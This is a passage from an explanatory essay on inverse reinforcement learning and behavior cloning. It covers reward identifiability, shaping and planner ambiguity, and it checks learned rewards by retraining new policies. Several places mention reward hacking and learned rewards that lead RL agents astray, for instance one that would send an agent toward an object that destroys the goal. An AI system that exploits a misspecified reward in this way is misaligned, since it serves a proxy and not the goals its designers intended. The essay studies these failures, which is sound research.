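The returns all shift by 16.1, so the differences between policies stay the same. This also holds with many states. Over an episode, each state's bonus cancels the one subtracted a step earlier, leaving only the starting state's bonus, which doesn't depend on the policy. The log-probabilities therefore rank policies as well as the true reward does, provided the environment and discount factor are the demonstrator's own and the demonstrator chooses as the model assumes.

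### Not enough to explain them

Now suppose the first action opens a left door into one room and the second opens a right door into another. Let the shaping bonus be 2 in the left room and 0 everywhere else. The reward for opening the left door falls from −0.22 to −2.02, the reward for opening the right door stays at −1.61, and the reward for every action in the left room rises by 2.

These rewards suggest different motives. Under the original pair, the demonstrator likes opening the left door, while under the shaped pair, the demonstrator slightly dislikes opening it but wants to be in the room behind it. Under both pairs, the demonstrator opens the left door 80% of the time. If someone swapped the rooms, the demonstrator would still open the left door 80% of the time under the original rewards, but only 10% of the time under the shaped rewards.

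The data can't settle which prediction is right without an added assumption. If rewards depend only on the room, not the door, the left room must be more valuable, and swapping the rooms would reduce the left door's share to 20%. Economists often assume instead that doing nothing has a reward of zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalizes this by fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that exactly one reward then fits. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that the reward to be transferred to a new environment is "defined only after fixing a normalization."

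Such an assumption has to come from knowledge of the task or from other data. In one simulation with 20 possible actions, the researchers added 5,000 recordings of outcomes, without the actions that led to them, to 2,500 recordings of behavior. The error in the recovered reward fell from 0.44 to 0.21 because the added recordings contained evidence about rewards that the behavior alone did not.

The maximum-entropy model is also an assumption. Any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is optimal for some reward under this model, even a policy that chooses actions by tossing a biased coin. Interpreting that policy's log-probabilities as rewards would mistake the coin's bias for a preference.

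### When a small class of rewards helps

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for BC requires a small set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) instead assume a small set of candidate rewards. They treat a whole answer as one action, which in the simplest case is either correct or incorrect. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ only in wording, so describing what makes a solution correct can be much easier than predicting which one a particular student will write.

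Maximum-likelihood cloning can fail even with two candidate rewards. Suppose a strict reward accepts only the answer 0, while a lenient one accepts both 0 and 1. The strict reward is the true one, so the answer in every demonstration is 0. The lenient reward also fits those demonstrations. A clone that may use any policy allowed by either reward can answer 0 on every question in the demonstrations and 1 on every new question, and still maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations. If almost all test questions are new, its accuracy is close to zero.

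Another clone with the same likelihood would answer 0 everywhere, and an ordinary neural network trained only on zeros probably would too. So the theorem shows only that likelihood doesn't guarantee success here, not that practical clones will fail.

Restricting the clone to policies that choose evenly among all the answers that are correct under some candidate reward creates a different problem. Suppose 101 answers to a question are correct under the true reward and 100 are correct under a false one, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. That answer has probability 1/100 under the false reward's policy and 1/101 under the true reward's, so maximum likelihood selects the false reward. The clone then chooses evenly among the false reward's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it gets. Repeating the demonstrated answer would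 have worked, but this policy class doesn't allow it.

Joshi and colleagues' own method starts by giving every candidate reward a weight of 1. For each question, it does the following:

1. Give the answer accepted by the candidates with the largest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer and discard every candidate that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining candidate that rejects the learner's own answer.

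The learner never finds out whether its answer was correct, but it makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. The demonstration is always correct under the true reward, so the learner never discards that candidate, and its weight doubles with every mistake. The total weight never grows, because the candidates whose weights double had no more combined weight than those discarded, and this limits how often the true reward's weight can double. With a million candidates, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes, whereas a simple majority vote can make about half a million in the worst case.

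This method can succeed without finding the true reward. With the strict and lenient rewards, it always answers 0, which both accept, and it never rules out the lenient one. The guarantee requires the true reward to be among the candidates, and the mistake bound assumes that every demonstration is correct, though Joshi and colleagues prove weaker guarantees for imperfect demonstrators. Keeping a separate weight for every possible setting of a large neural network would be impractical.

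Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result about finding the reward. They first show that BC over a class of policies is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL over the log-probabilities of those policies, so IRL can do better than BC only by using a different class of rewards. They study rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, such as a driver's travel time and tolls.

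For this class, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The mismatch between the expert's and the learner's trajectories shrinks at the same rate, down to the mismatch that remains under the best reward in the class. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank at a rate of 1/√n, so 100 times as many demonstrations reduced them by a factor of 10 instead of 100.

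The theorem has several conditions:

- The features are bounded, and any change in the weights changes the best policy's behavior.
- The learner knows the environment well enough to find the best policy for each reward.
- The number of demonstrations is above a threshold that depends on the problem.

If no weighted sum explains the expert, the method converges to the one that fits best, which needn't reflect the expert's goals.

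BC achieves a similar rate when d known features describe the policy directly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend IRL when the reward is simple and the policy is hard to describe, and BC in the opposite case. For example, a driver may care about only two things but need a different turn at every junction in a city, which favors IRL. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's results are theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

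### Preferences or mistakes

All of these results assume something about how well the demonstrator pursues the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, which includes all the person's biases and errors. The planner turns the reward into behavior, which is all an observer sees.

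Any reward can then explain any behavior. The proof simply chooses a planner that produces the observed behavior whatever the reward is. One would normally answer such an argument by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed behavior.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner maximizes immediate reward.
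- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner minimizes immediate reward.

A realistic account of someone's goals and biases takes longer to state than any of these. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives another explanation of about the same length. If the demonstrator in the 80/20 example tends to choose the worse action, the rewards become 0.22 and 1.61, and the demonstrator prefers the second action.

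The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language used to state it. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on the choice of language, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn a transferable reward by choosing which environments to observe the expert in. This addresses the ambiguity in the two-door example, but it can't show whether the expert is pursuing a goal or systematically avoiding it, because reversing both the reward and the planner would leave the behavior unchanged in every environment.

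Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states one such assumption, a limit on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of the best possible return. A reward is possible only if every demonstrator's shortfall under it is within the limit. Each new demonstrator can rule out more rewards, and with enough variety among them, none has to be close to optimal. A constant reward still satisfies every limit because it makes all behavior equally good, so the method needs a further rule to exclude it.

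Asking people for comparisons adds information, as the InitShift task showed, but using the Bradley-Terry model also requires an assumption about how a rater's answers relate to the reward. Fitting the model to answers from a rater who consistently preferred the worse clip would produce the opposite reward.

### Training a new policy on the reward

In a simulator, researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing the true reward themselves and checking what a method recovers. McKinney and colleagues did this in the HalfCheetah experiments where longer training of the original policy led to worse new policies. They trained the original policy for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps and learned each reward from 2,000 synthetic comparisons. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky run.

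A smaller experiment shows how a reward can fail this test. An agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The original policy spent little time in the other room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and the reward network sometimes assigned very high values there by accident. Some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so the usual benchmark score would not have revealed the problem.

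In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found similar failures in rewards learned from demonstrations. They gave a GAIL-style method 100 expert trajectories, then trained a new policy on the final reward in the same simulator. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy's true return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it stopped improving before reaching the best performance.

They attribute this to a shortcut in modern methods. Older IRL algorithms trained a policy fully on each reward before changing the reward. GAIL changes both a little at a time, so its final reward has only had to guide a policy that was already good. Sapora and colleagues made three main changes:

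- They trained the classifier on behavior from all earlier policies, not just the latest.
- They averaged five classifiers, each trained on data from a different policy.
- They occasionally restarted a policy from random values, so that the classifiers kept seeing clumsy behavior.

New policies trained on the resulting rewards did much better, though learning was still slow on Walker and Ant. A shaping term chosen to speed up learning improved results further, and the Hopper and Humanoid policies then matched or exceeded the expert.

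They also tested the rewards on robots with different limb lengths and joint ranges, using ten variations of each robot. BC did much worse on these variations than on the original robots, and policies trained on the learned rewards did better than BC. IRL is meant to provide this kind of transfer. But the IRL policies were also trained on the changed robots, so a constant-reward control would help show how much of the advantage came from the learned reward.

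Later results are more encouraging, with some exceptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the retraining test on hand-written rewards that its method corrected using human feedback. New policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used to correct the reward. The paper suggests training for the same number of steps, which is useful advice, but a reward that works only up to a certain amount of training still favors something other than the intended behavior.

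*IR³* (2026) applies the test to a language model. It reconstructs the reward behind a trained model and then trains another model on that reward. The new model won 48.1% of comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean they were equal. Imitating the original model's answers gave 38.5%. Direct Preference Optimization, which treats the original model's answers as preferred and doesn't build a separate reward, gave 49.6%. The reconstructed reward was therefore good enough to train on, but the new model's performance alone doesn't show that an explicit reward was necessary.

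### Comparing the reward itself

A new policy trained on a wrong reward can also succeed. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* describes a reward network fitted to the true reward on an expert's recorded steps in a small grid world. The network matched the true reward on those steps by relying on a different feature of the scene. Policies trained on the two rewards had almost identical returns, even in a second environment where the rewards differed substantially. The learned reward would still have encouraged an agent to approach an object that destroyed the goal.

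When researchers know the true reward, they can compare it with the learned one directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because the rewards −0.22 and −1.61 would look different from 1.39 and 0, even though the two pairs differ only by a constant. EPIC, the measure McKinney and colleagues used, removes the effects of shaping and scale, then calculates the distance between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps. The choice matters because a reward may be accurate where the expert goes and wrong elsewhere.

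In a 10-by-10 grid, the EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one increased after about 400,000 training steps, but new policies trained on the learned reward did not get noticeably worse. Both measurements can be correct, because an error in the reward matters for a policy only if it changes which behavior is best.

Neither test covers every use of a reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel behavior, sets out which evidence supports which claims. Predicting unseen trips supports a claim about prediction, and success in a new city or population supports a claim about transfer. A claim to have recovered people's preferences needs evidence from a real intervention, such as a new toll, or from data generated from known preferences.

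### Published claims about motives

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that "rewards are intrinsic to the agent's motives," whereas policies also depend on the environment. Their method learns the rewards of many agents together, so that one agent's behavior can fill gaps in another's. In tests, it recovered known rewards even in states that an agent had not visited, and it predicted behavior in changed environments better than the alternatives. Behavior cloning was competitive when the environment stayed the same but got worse as the environment changed.

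These are much better tests than a benchmark score. But the method assumes that agents choose as maximum-entropy IRL describes and that their rewards satisfy a known normalization. The results show that the method can recover a reward under suitable assumptions, but not that real people's motives satisfy those assumptions.

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) studied 3,186 real voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They write in their introduction that IRL "recovers the underlying objectives that guide decisions." Nobody knows the captains' true rewards, so the team used three indirect tests: predicting the next move, producing realistic routes and training a new policy on the frozen reward.

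Different methods did best on different tests. A simple weighted sum of features produced the most realistic routes but was the worst at predicting moves and at training new policies. AIRL, the variant of GAIL designed to recover a reward, predicted moves better, but the routes derived from its reward were more than ten times too long. New policies trained on that reward still reached 59% of their destinations, compared with 8.9% for random moves. Policies trained on GAIL's frozen classifier, which wasn't designed to recover a reward, did at least as well, reaching 61.7%. BC predicted individual moves better than GAIL.

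Reaching the destination may not require much knowledge of a captain's objectives. The learned rewards could use the ship's position relative to its goal, so a simple reward for getting closer might do equally well and would be a useful control. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to evaluate a learned reward, a more cautious claim than the one in their introduction.

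*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) says that its recovered reward "captures meaningful behavioral differences." Policies trained on the reward performed well in simulated maze and kitchen tasks, and the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones in two harder manipulation tasks. These results support the claim as worded, but they would not support a claim about intent, because a reward can separate skilled from clumsy movements by their smoothness without representing the goal.

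### If good behavior was the only aim

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody needed the true reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this for a policy that only has to work in its training environment. Ho and Ermon designed GAIL for imitation, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly aim for correct answers rather than matching the demonstrator. It would be unfair to criticize such methods for failing to recover a reward.

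The reply fails when someone reuses the learned reward to train a stronger policy, applies it in a new environment or reads it as an account of what a person values. In those cases, the reward has to be accurate for behavior that the original policy never produced. The policies that spun a pole in either direction, depending on people's preferences, are better evidence of that accuracy than a high score on the demonstrated task.

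One could also define preferences as whatever predicts a person's choices. This definition is close to economists' idea of revealed preference, and it avoids difficult questions about motives. But it also implies that a clone that predicts the choices equally well has learned the person's preferences, and that its log-probabilities are the reward.
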